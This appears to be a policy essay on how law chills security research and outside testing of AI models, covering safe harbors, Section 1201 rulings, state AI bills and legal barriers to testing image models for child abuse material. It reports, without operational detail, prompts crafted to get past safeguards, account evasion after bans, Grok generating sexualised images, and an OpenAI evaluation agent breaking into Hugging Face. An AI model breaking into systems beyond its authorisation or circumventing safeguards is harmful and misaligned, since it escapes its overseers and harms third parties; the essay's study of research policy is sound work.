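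The record industry announced the same day that it had never intended to sue. Felten's team still asked a federal court to declare that they could publish, and they presented the paper at another conference in August, after the industry promised not to sue over it. In November, Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the case because nobody was still threatening the team. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001), he thought the researchers' subjective feeling of being chilled was not enough to sustain the case, which was also the Supreme Court's position in Laird v. Tatum. Brown noted that all the papers had since appeared. The withdrawn one had reportedly been on the internet before the workshop.

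The episode is the best-known example of chilling in security research, but little speech was lost. The formal presentation came four months late, and people could read the paper in the meantime. The team also had help that most researchers lack, including lawyers from two universities and EFF. The researchers tried to withdraw a related paper from a second conference too, and failed only because the organisers had already put it on CDs. The judge was probably right that the dispute was over, but the industry's assurances came too late to save the April presentation. The dismissal also did not clarify the reach of Section 1201.

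Legal uncertainty had a more serious effect in 2005. Software on several million Sony BMG music CDs hid itself on customers' computers and opened a security hole that other programs could use. Felten and Halderman (2005) told the US Copyright Office that they had known of problems with the software almost a month before the public did but delayed publication to consult lawyers. They were asking for a change in the law, so they had a reason to emphasise its role, but they described a specific delay and the reason for it. Earlier publication would have carried risks too, since malicious code that exploited the hole appeared within days of another researcher's disclosure. But publicity also pushed Sony BMG to recall the CDs.

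### Asking 75 companies for permission

Opponents of reform could fairly say that such stories proved little. In 2014 the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, argued that supporters of a security exemption to Section 1201 had hardly shown that researchers were declining to test. It also said that almost all software companies already had processes for working with outsiders. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues set out to check both claims.

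For one study, two professors and two independent researchers with established reputations wrote to makers of consumer electronics and software. Each email named a product and asked for permission to evaluate and alter it and possibly bypass its security. About half mentioned Section 1201, which made no significant difference. If a company didn't reply, the researcher sent a registered letter to its legal department, though the American independent researcher skipped this step.

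The team excluded 16 companies from its main comparison because it had no proof they had received the request, and six others because it had ended its exchanges with them, usually after they asked for a phone call.

| | Academics | Independents |
|---|---|---|
| Companies contacted | 38 | 37 |
| Left out: no proof of receipt | 0 | 16 |
| Left out: exchange ended by the team | 5 | 1 |
| Companies counted | 33 | 20 |
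| Permission granted | 13 | 2 |
| Granted, as a share of those counted | 39% | 10% |
| Granted, as a share of those contacted | 34% | 5% |

The gap between academics and independents was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and the exclusions made it smaller. But the comparison depends on very few people, and at least 17 of the 20 independent requests counted came from one researcher in the EU. The academics also happened to write to more companies with a public policy on reporting flaws (15 of 33, against 3 of 20). Such companies seemed more willing to agree, so part of the academics' advantage may have been luck.

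The team refused phone calls to keep its exchanges uniform. A real applicant would have taken the calls, so the study probably understates how many companies would give permission. But 13 of the 15 companies that agreed set conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published report. Only 18 of the 53 companies counted had a public policy on reporting flaws, far fewer than the Business Software Alliance's claim would suggest.

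This experiment measured companies' attitudes, not whether researchers stayed silent. A company's refusal to give permission doesn't make a test illegal, and its lawyer has nothing to gain by giving up a possible claim. The team did see some silence incidentally, when three researchers who had agreed to take part changed their minds. But two of them feared retribution from companies that they worked with or that funded some of their projects, which has little to do with anti-hacking law.

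### How many researchers held back

To measure the chilling effect directly, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited 1,369 people who had posted on security mailing lists to take a survey, and 110 (8%) gave usable answers. The low response rate could distort the results in either direction. If none of the people who didn't respond had ever received a legal threat, the true rate of threats would be under 2%, not the 22% in the sample. But the survey could also have missed people who left the field because of a threat, since they would no longer post on its mailing lists. The invitation mentioned only "challenges" in security research, so it gave people with legal grievances no special reason to respond.

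Respondents rated five possible reasons for having decided not to study a target. Four were distractors unrelated to law: the product was unpopular, the work would take too long, the researcher lacked data, and the researcher lacked computing power. The distractors kept the survey's purpose from being obvious and provided a baseline, since some people will agree with almost any statement. Over 38% agreed or strongly agreed that legal concerns had made them skip a target. Nearly a quarter strongly agreed, about 1.5 times the average share who strongly agreed with the distractors.

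The legal question also drew strong disagreement from 40 people, slightly more than the distractors' average of 35.5, and it divided respondents more sharply than the other questions did. Legal risk is apparently decisive for some researchers and irrelevant to many others.

About 49% of the researchers surveyed by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues said they had feared legal action over their research. Of these, 31% said legal concerns had never made them skip a target. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues infer that this group went ahead despite their fear, which is plausible, although some might still have published late or left out a product's name. More surprisingly, a quarter of those who had never feared legal action agreed that legal concerns had made them skip a target. Some may have avoided risky products so early that they had nothing to fear, or they may have read the questions differently.

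Counting only the respondents who reported being deterred in answer to both questions gives a more cautious estimate of roughly 18% of the sample, about half the headline figure. Just over half of the fearful respondents, or about 29 people, said that fear had stopped or changed a project, and about 20 of them had also agreed that they had skipped a target for legal reasons.

Some written answers describe real losses. One respondent destroyed their notes, and another kept a flaw secret for ten years. The survey can't show how much research the public lost overall, because its questions didn't cover what people did instead. A researcher who avoids a litigious company's camera may test a competitor's, which helps the competitor's customers.

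### What happened to the people who got threats

Interviews can trace how a worry leads a researcher to abandon a paper. In *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had dealt with legal risk in the United States or Britain. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to eight professionals who had together supported thousands of researchers.

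Participants in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) named contract law most often as a source of risk, well ahead of the CFAA. The DMCA, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud followed, in that order. Many essential tests may breach the terms of service of the system under study, and participants noted that real attackers ignore those terms.

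Some researchers had abandoned projects or cancelled talks. Others kept private stockpiles of flaws they were afraid to report. Three had been offered "life-changing money" for theirs, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary of the study by the advocacy group disclose.io. One told the interviewers they had been tempted but had refused. In such cases, fear of anti-hacking law leaves the product unfixed and the dangerous information with one poorly protected person. AI may increase the danger, because attackers with good tools can find a stockpiled flaw too. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had helped find 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, of which 97 had been patched when Park and Thomas wrote.

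This study can't support Disclose.io's claim that stockpiling happens "at scale". Park and Thomas deliberately looked for people with experience of legal risk, and Pisaniello and colleagues caution that the data are not suited to quantitative comparison. The interviews are more useful for showing how threats work. Researchers said threats were highly disruptive and costly even when the legal basis was weak, while one lawyer said companies often backed down as soon as a researcher had counsel.

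The interviews also cast doubt on the 2017 study's guess that academics are harder to intimidate because their university's lawyers will defend them. Participants' experiences with institutional lawyers were more often bad than good. Those who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry.

A survey by two journalists covers more people but is less reliable. Dissent Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. They advertised the survey as being about threats, so people who had been threatened had the most reason to respond. The report gives the share who had received legal threats as about half in one place and 69% in another. The figures are consistent if the 69% refers only to the 86 people who reported some kind of threat, which would be 59 people, or 53% of the whole sample. Comparing this with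 the 22% in the 2017 survey would not show that threats had become more common, because the two samples were recruited so differently.

Of the respondents who had received legal threats, 63% did not retract or change their work. Of those who had received threats from criminals, including some death threats, 85% did not. The groups are small and overlap, but legal threats may well silence people more effectively. Some respondents retracted or delayed work because their employer didn't want a legal fight, and an employer has less reason to give in to an anonymous criminal. Overall, 44% of respondents said fear of threats had affected their work, but that figure combines legal and criminal threats.

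### What the remedies changed

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from Section 1201's ban on bypassing digital locks. The Librarian exempted CDs with security flaws in 2006, and in 2015 approved a broader exemption for good-faith security research, which later reviews expanded. A researcher who unlocks a lawfully bought device to test its security now has a legal defence against a Section 1201 claim. But the exemption expires unless the Librarian renews it, and it doesn't cover distributing tools or protect anyone from other laws. In 2024 the Librarian renewed it but declined to create a separate one for research on AI systems.

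The Justice Department announced in May 2022 that federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Together with Van Buren, the policy removed much of the criminal risk under that law, but it is guidance that a later attorney general can withdraw. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so someone who runs a test in December 2026 depends on the policy lasting until December 2031. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. It also doesn't cover fraud charges, which *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) identifies as a neglected risk for computer scientists.

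Felten's experience shows that an informal promise may do little to reassure a researcher. In 2001 the government told the court that the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying access controls, and the record industry said he should publish. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) reported that his team had decided not to appeal because of these assurances, though they would have preferred an enforceable ruling. When Felten learned of the flaw in Sony BMG's CDs less than four years later, he still consulted his lawyers before telling the public.

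Companies can offer protection themselves by publishing a disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report flaws and often promises not to sue those who follow the rules. Bug bounty programs also pay for reports. The owner's permission is a strong defence against a claim of unauthorised access, so these programs can remove more legal risk than a prosecutor's guidance. They can also restrict what researchers publish. Albert warns in *Everything Old Is New Again* that the confidentiality terms of some bug bounty platforms can stop researchers from ever sharing what they found. In the SDMI challenge, the agreement that invited researchers to attack the watermarks similarly became the basis for the later threat against Felten.

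A company can also withdraw its promise when it dislikes the findings. Voatz did so in 2020 after MIT researchers found flaws in its mobile voting app. According to Lawfare, Voatz denied the findings, removed its legal protections for independent researchers and, by some accounts, reported one of them to the FBI. HackerOne, the platform that ran Voatz's bug bounty, then dropped the company, but that penalty came too late to help the researcher.

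Britain is working on a more durable remedy, a statutory defence for security researchers that courts would have to apply whoever was in government. The government committed in late 2025 to revising the Computer Misuse Act, and by May 2026 the Home Office was drafting the defence (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). The main difficulty is defining good faith so that criminals can't use it as an excuse. Even a well-written defence may help a researcher only after the police have investigated.

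Nobody has yet compared the amount of security research before and after any of these changes, so their effect is unknown. Park and Thomas finished their interviews in January 2026, after the American reforms, but many of the incidents they heard about were older. Participants said some risks had fallen but weren't sure the improvements would last.

The American and British legal reforms mostly do not address the problem that participants named most often. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the analytics firm hiQ probably did not violate the CFAA by collecting public profiles from LinkedIn, but a lower court found later that year that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Companies can fix this by changing their terms, but an AI company may see little benefit in inviting outsiders to publish its model's failures.

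## Outside researchers who test commercial AI models

The best-known AI models run on their developers' computers, so outsiders can test them only through accounts that the developers can close. A security researcher who buys a camera can take it apart even if the maker objects, but someone testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice has to use it under a contract that the developer wrote and can change.

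### Flaws that involve no break-in

Existing protections for security researchers, such as the Justice Department's 2022 policy and the exemption from Section 1201, were designed for flaws that let an intruder into a system. Many failures of AI models involve no intruder. A model may favour job applicants of one race, or produce a sexual image of a real person, when a paying customer types a request into the ordinary chat window.

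Company programs for reporting flaws usually cover only security research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. For example, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the older of two template promises that the bug bounty platform offers its customers, covers "Good Faith Security Research" and advises researchers to ask first if their plans are borderline. A test for racial bias is a different activity from security research, so the advice on borderline plans doesn't cover it.

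Companies and outside testers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Both will agree that strangers shouldn't be able to read customers' passwords, but they may not agree that a joke is hateful or that an answer about vaccines is misleading. A company that sees no flaw has little reason to consider the test helpful.

### The list of banned requests is also the test plan

AI companies' usage policies prohibit requests for many kinds of output, including some that are legal. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the testing that had exposed weak safeguards.

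One research team tested chatbots on 13 kinds of request drawn from OpenAI's own usage policy, including hate speech, fraud and health advice. This is a sensible way to find out whether a company's safeguards work, but almost any such test breaches the policy it checks.

OpenAI still prohibits attempts to circumvent safeguards, which *Our commitment to community safety* lists alongside terrorism and weapons development. The company automatically scans content and behavior, reviews flagged accounts, and can cut off access. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025 and found large differences in how strict and specific the restrictions were, with particular complications for security researchers and computational social scientists. A researcher who wants to run the same test on models from all five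 companies therefore has to interpret five sets of terms.

Companies have good reasons to police misuse. The same request may come from a tester or from someone planning a fraud, and the wording often doesn't reveal which. Suspending an account also costs the company only one subscription, while suing a researcher would cost more and attract attention to the flaw. Longpre and colleagues reported suspensions at several companies, but no lawsuit against anyone for testing a model.

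### The 2024 appeal for a safe harbor

Longpre and 22 co-authors published their paper in March 2024, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The authors knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work, and Midjourney had suspended the most in the cases they knew of. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or what the researchers were doing.

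"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes one case. The artist Reid Southen, working with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, showed that the image generator Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned Southen, who opened two more accounts to complete the project. Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. Southen also co-wrote the paper.

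The table compares how seven companies treated users they accused of breaking their rules, and it includes the suspensions that the authors knew about. All of it describes early 2024.

| Company | Gave users some justification | Offered an appeal | Suspended researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | None known |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
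| Meta | No | No | None known |
| Midjourney | No | Yes | Yes, most often |
| Cohere | No | No | None known |

Meta's clean record means little, because anyone could download its Llama 2 model and test it without an account. Some of the companies had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the protection least reliable when the findings embarrass the company.

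One of two commitments that Longpre and colleagues proposed is a legal safe harbor, in which a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules. The company would waive the conflicting parts of its terms, make no claim under the DMCA and treat the research as authorised under the CFAA. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and usually keep details confidential for up to 90 days. A court could later check whether they had met these conditions, so a criminal couldn't gain protection simply by claiming to be a researcher.

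A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or that the company run an open appeals process and reinstate people it wrongly suspended. This protection matters more in practice than a promise not to sue, which is of limited use to a researcher who was never going to be sued but has just lost access to the model.

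Advance approval works best for people with an institution to vouch for them, and an appeal helps only after the research has stopped. Neither removes criminal liability, which is a serious obstacle for anyone testing whether image models can produce child abuse material.

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the same argument to Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. Congress had encouraged bug bounties and legal protection for security research but had done nothing similar for AI safety.

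### What the Copyright Office decided

Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for a Section 1201 exemption to allow research on bias in generative AI models. Supporters wanted it to cover broader "trustworthiness" research, including tests for discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of such work.

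The opponents included the organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which worried that an exemption for anything containing AI would extend to disc players. The opponents also argued that the supporters had blamed the wrong rule, and that account agreements were what stood in researchers' way. At a hearing in April 2024, Englund, speaking for Joint Creators II, said that if fear of breaking a service's terms was "killing projects", an exemption wouldn't help, because the Office cannot excuse anyone from a contract.

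The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office and advises the Librarian of Congress, largely accepted that argument. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), supporters had to show that Section 1201 was what kept researchers from lawfully getting the access they needed. The Register found that they hadn't, because a company could still close researchers' accounts even if the Librarian granted the exemption. The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024.

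The refusal contained good news for testers. Section 1201 applies only when someone gets around a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The Register considered the techniques that the supporters had described and concluded that they probably fell outside it:

- A researcher who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with valid credentials. Most federal district courts that have considered the point have held that this isn't circumvention.
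- A limit on how fast people can send requests asks them to wait. It doesn't require a key or a password.
- A safeguard against harmful answers doesn't lock the model, since countless other requests pass through it. A prompt written to get past the safeguard goes through the same processing as any other prompt.
- Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, but it can do so by accident too, which suggests that the safeguards were never an effective lock.

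The Register added that this was not an approval of the conduct. Hacking a login system could still break the law, and the conclusion about some ways around usage limits came from what the Register called a thin record. The analysis covered only models that companies offer as online services. In a piece co-written by Harley Geiger, who had argued for the exemption, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the clarification but warned that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal, and that the CFAA still applies. The Register's reading doesn't bind a court, although it would help a researcher who received a threatening letter.

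Boucher, who works on online trust and safety and had asked for the exemption, found that a major image generator reliably produced non-consensual nude images, which the company's terms prohibited. The company had no program or private contact for reporting flaws, so Boucher published the finding. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced it and wrote an article, and the company suspended Boucher's account without an explanation or an appeal. A second journalist found that the flaw was still there.

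Boucher told the Copyright Office that opening a second account to check for a fix might break the DMCA, and that this risk had made Boucher "extremely reluctant" to run similar tests on any platform. Most accounts of chilling in AI research are less specific about who was deterred, from what test, and for what legal reason.

The case is imperfect evidence. Boucher didn't know about the DMCA risk when publishing, so the law didn't affect that decision, and Boucher wrote the statement to support a campaign for an exemption. The company could also argue that publishing an unfixed flaw told abusers where to look. But it had given Boucher nowhere else to report the flaw, and the abandoned follow-up would have shown whether people were still at risk.

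The supporters' other evidence concerned account restrictions. In one study of how well chatbots resist manipulation, the researchers left Baidu's Ernie out of their main test, partly because it worked best in Chinese and partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. The risk of suspension also limited them to a smaller experiment on Ernie. They reported no such trouble with models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The Register accepted that account rules and usage limits had restricted the work but saw no sign that Section 1201 had. The paper by Longpre and colleagues, which the supporters cited as proof of a chilling effect, gave no example of a project dropped because of that law.

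This was a fair test for an official who can waive only Section 1201, but it leaves open how much research the contracts deter.

The Register invited supporters to come back with better evidence, and the next three-yearly review is under way. Petitions for new exemptions closed on 24 August 2026, and in October the U.S. Copyright Office sorted them into ten classes. The summary in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives the subject of only one class, on repair, so it does not show whether anyone has asked again for an AI exemption. The Register intends to recommend renewing the existing exemption for security research, which would extend it until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence.

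### New promises and who has made them

In January 2026, HackerOne tried to fill the gap with a second template promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if someone else brings a claim over the authorised work, according to HackerOne (2026). CyberScoop reported that the scheme is meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security.

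This would provide most of the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted. But it is voluntary, and HackerOne named no AI developer as an adopter when it announced the scheme. The announcement mentioned Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer. The promise also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank adopts it for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, the bank can't stop the model's developer from suspending testers.

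AI developers' own invitations to report problems are still easier to use for security flaws than for other kinds of problem. OpenAI, for instance, asks outsiders to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and pays for some reports through its bug bounty. A tester with evidence of political bias would have to work out whether it counts as one of these.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broader company programs to receive the reports, and a way to pass them on to other developers whose models might share the flaw. In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidance on preventing misuse of AI. It recommended that developers publish a disclosure policy, offer a safe harbor to outside safety researchers who act in good faith, and support "vetted"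 researchers. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST had not finished it by August 2026.

### State laws on attacks "assisted by" a model

Security researchers also use AI models to test other systems, and they can lose that help when a developer tightens its filters. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published by disclose.io in August 2026, examines how ten bills from seven states affect this kind of work. Four had already become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York.

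The bills require large AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm and, in some states, to undergo audits. They create no offences or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for them.

A pending Michigan bill and one of the Illinois bills would have developers plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" an AI model. If a hospital hires someone to probe its network and that person uses a chatbot to sort the results, the chatbot has assisted with something that looks like an attack, and the wording doesn't mention consent. The laws in California, Illinois and New York are narrower because they concern models that act without meaningful human oversight. Connecticut uses similar wording and also defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes the hospital's test.

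Even the broadest version, read literally, does not cover ordinary security work. The Michigan bill applies only to incidents that cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the same amount of damage.

The argument for a chilling effect therefore depends on how a developer complies. A developer can't wait for a catastrophe, so it tries to limit the model's ability to cause one. It lists hacking as a risk in its published plan and then has to show that it has acted on it. Filters are the obvious measure, but they can't easily tell a tester from an attacker, a difficulty that NIST's draft also acknowledged. A company lawyer who has to defend the plan to an auditor will find it easier to justify refusing a request than making an exception for a tester.

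Most steps in this chain follow from the laws or from NIST's guidance. Disclose.io acknowledges that the last step, in which the laws make filters stricter than they would otherwise be, is an inference. Developers were refusing requests for hacking help before legislators drafted any of these bills.

In July 2026, an OpenAI evaluation agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The people investigating the break-in tried to analyse it with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them, so they used a freely downloadable model on their own machines. The work was lawful and urgent, and it went ahead only because an alternative existed. It is unclear whether any state law caused the refusals. disclose.io describes the incident as predating most of the measures, but California's law had been in force since January, and developers could have seen others coming.

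disclose.io suggests that each bill state that it doesn't require developers to refuse, restrict or monitor good-faith security research on systems the user is authorised to test. The sentence would change no legal duty, but a company's lawyer could cite it, and developers could no longer use the laws as an excuse for restricting such research. It is unclear whether the state laws will survive, because a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would prevent states from imposing many new duties on AI developers.

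### Which tests go missing

Terms of service haven't stopped outside researchers from publishing a great deal of red teaming. Longpre and colleagues cited many such studies, including work on persuasion, image generators and less widely spoken languages. They also acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The Register found many studies of online models in the record that had apparently gone ahead without interference.

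Uncertain rules may have changed what people test. Longpre and colleagues found that most of the research concentrated on models from Meta and OpenAI. Researchers told them that some colleagues waited for others to go first, chose harmless text over more provocative images, or shared sensitive findings only with friends. If the rules are having this effect, the number of papers could keep rising while the riskiest questions go unanswered.

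Some of this pattern has ordinary explanations. A model that researchers can download costs nothing per question and doesn't change halfway through a study. OpenAI's models attract attention because so many people use them. The reports of caution came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research. This group excludes anyone who gave up before starting, but it also favours people with complaints about the companies. These discussions can't provide a rate of deterrence like the one that Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tried to estimate for security researchers in 2017.

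The documented cases include both direct obstruction of tests and decisions by researchers to cut back because they feared the consequences. Midjourney obstructed Southen's work by closing Southen's accounts, but Southen carried on. The researchers who cut back their tests of Ernie had already run into suspensions and expected more. Only Boucher described giving up future tests out of fear of the law. There is very little direct evidence of tests that people never began. Researchers have probably avoided some tests because the terms are broad and the penalty is immediate, but the number is unknown.

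The burden probably falls most heavily on researchers without an institution behind them, although the evidence is a handful of cases. Southen and Boucher, both independent, lost their accounts and had no university to take up their complaints. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its research programs, while applicants without connections might hear nothing. New rules may widen the gap. New York's law exempts accredited universities doing academic AI research from developers' duties but has no equivalent exemption for independent researchers, and NIST's draft suggested giving "verified organizations" earlier access to a model's ability to find security flaws.

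Academics also have something to lose, because a university laboratory may need the same account for all its other work, and one suspension could halt projects unrelated to the risky test. That gives established researchers a reason to avoid provoking a company, even when they could survive a legal threat. An independent appeals process open to anyone with an account would help researchers inside and outside universities, whereas approval through universities would mostly help academics.

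## Testing image models for child abuse material

Making child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a serious crime in the United States, Britain and Germany, even for someone who means to prevent abuse. An AI company can exempt testers it trusts from its terms of service, but the criminal law still applies to them and to its own staff. A developer may therefore have to break the law to find out whether its image model can produce CSAM.

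### Why a good purpose is no excuse

Laws against CSAM exist mainly to protect the children in the pictures, who suffer again whenever someone copies or views the images. A good motive doesn't undo that harm, so the exceptions are few and mostly cover police and regulators. American prosecutors have to prove that defendants knew what the material was, but not that they intended harm.

The bans also cover AI-generated images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet confirms that creating, possessing or distributing AI-made child abuse images is already illegal in Britain. Germany also punishes generating, possessing and distributing CSAM, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026).

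American law has more gaps. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images made without real children. Congress responded with a statute that covers such images only if they are legally obscene, as the law firm Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and researcher at Stanford, concluded in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not, for example, fake pornographic images of real teenage girls. This protection does little to help testers, who can't know in advance which kind of image a model will produce. A model trained on photographs of real children may reproduce one of their faces.

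Federal law also gives people charged with possession a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. But the defence doesn't cover making the images, and a thorough test could easily produce more than two.

The prohibition is therefore fairly clear, but testers can't predict whether a prosecutor would charge them. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy", but he cited no prosecutions (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). Charges against a company trying to make its model safer seem unlikely. But an engineer who ran the test would personally risk prison and a place on the sex offenders' register, so even a remote chance of being charged could stop a test.

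### What the Stanford researchers found

For a 2025 study of AI-generated CSAM, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed victims and people in schools, technology companies, law enforcement and legislatures. They found that legal risk was hindering red teaming for this material at the companies that build mainstream models. Pfefferkorn told the journalist Jasmine Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders don't observe those limits (Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

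The interviews can't show how many tests companies dropped, and AI developers were only one of the groups in a broad study. A company with weak safeguards also has a reason to blame the law. Platform staff told the researchers they thought AI-made CSAM was still uncommon on their services, so some companies may have seen little need to test.

Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, gives a more convincing account because it has no obvious reason to neglect the problem. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it could, but doesn't "because there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". Some of the tests Thorn avoids may well be lawful, so this counts as a chilling effect. Thorn also depends on partners with legal authority to store and review CSAM. When one of its models performs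 badly, its engineers have to wait for the partners' feedback, which slows the work.

Some companies still test. Meta, Microsoft and the image-sharing site Civitai were among those that committed in 2024 to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic said its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but gave no details. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, the industry's Tech Coalition advises companies to make their tests realistic while staying within the law. Companies are most likely to skip tests that would confirm a safeguard had failed, because the proof would be an illegal image. Few companies discuss the subject in public, and Mithani suggests that they may fear legal consequences if they do. If so, the law is also suppressing information about how well companies test.

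### Grok and the charge of neglect

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok publicly posted the resulting images, some of which sexualised children. Pfefferkorn responded with an opinion article urging Congress to hold hearings and pass a safe harbor for responsible testing. According to Newser's summary, Pfefferkorn noted that the Justice Department had adopted its 2022 policy on security research only after serious Russian hacks.

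Pfefferkorn also thought companies like xAI could do more. The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, agreed that the law should change but doubted that xAI was very interested in making its model safer.

The episode supports that doubt. Every American developer is subject to the same federal law on CSAM, so the law can't explain why Grok failed on a scale that its main rivals' image tools did not. Most of the people whom users digitally undressed were adults, and the CSAM laws didn't prevent xAI from testing Grok on pictures of adult volunteers. In mid-January 2026, after an international outcry, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The company could have adopted that rule before launch without producing any illegal images.

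The legal barrier to testing still matters once a company has safeguards. If xAI wanted to confirm that its new block worked on pictures of children, a failed test could itself be a crime. Fear of prosecution can explain why a careful developer doesn't know how well its safeguards work, but it is a poor explanation for why a developer has almost none.

### Britain's plan to approve testers

The British government had proposed a change before the Grok episode. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), published in November, the Home Office wrote that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test for CSAM. The bill then before Parliament already included a power for ministers to authorise tests of models that offenders had adapted to produce CSAM. The government's amendments extended this power to ordinary AI models, and to tests for extreme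 pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April, and the testing power in section 111 came into force on 29 June. But the section protects nobody until ministers make regulations that create a defence for testers, win Parliament's approval for them, and then authorise particular people or organisations. The regulations can impose fees and conditions, and can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

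By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have made any regulations or approved any testers, so a developer that tests its model in Britain today has no more protection than it had before the Act. The campaign group CARE expected technology companies and child-protection charities to do the testing (*Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse*, 2025). The Home Office wants the power to cover government staff as well.

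A charity that studies offenders' models could face a new charge if ministers bring section 72 of the Act into force before the testing regulations. Section 72 will make it an offence to make or possess an image generator designed or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The section was not in force in the version of the Act published in August. It includes a defence for people who prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. This might cover such a charity, but the charity would have to prove it after being charged. The UK government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

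British approval would not bind American prosecutors, so an American company could authorise its London staff to run the tests and still risk a federal charge if the images reached its servers or employees in the United States.

The Act helps companies that want to test, but it doesn't require anyone to. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked how a legal requirement to test models would affect the production of CSAM. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the bill would ensure developers could test for and fix weaknesses, and that no option was off the table (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

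### An exception in Arkansas, none in federal law

Arkansas included an exception for adversarial testing in its law on possessing CSAM. Mithani reported in September 2025 that some other states had done the same. Federal law had no equivalent protection for companies or researchers, and a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

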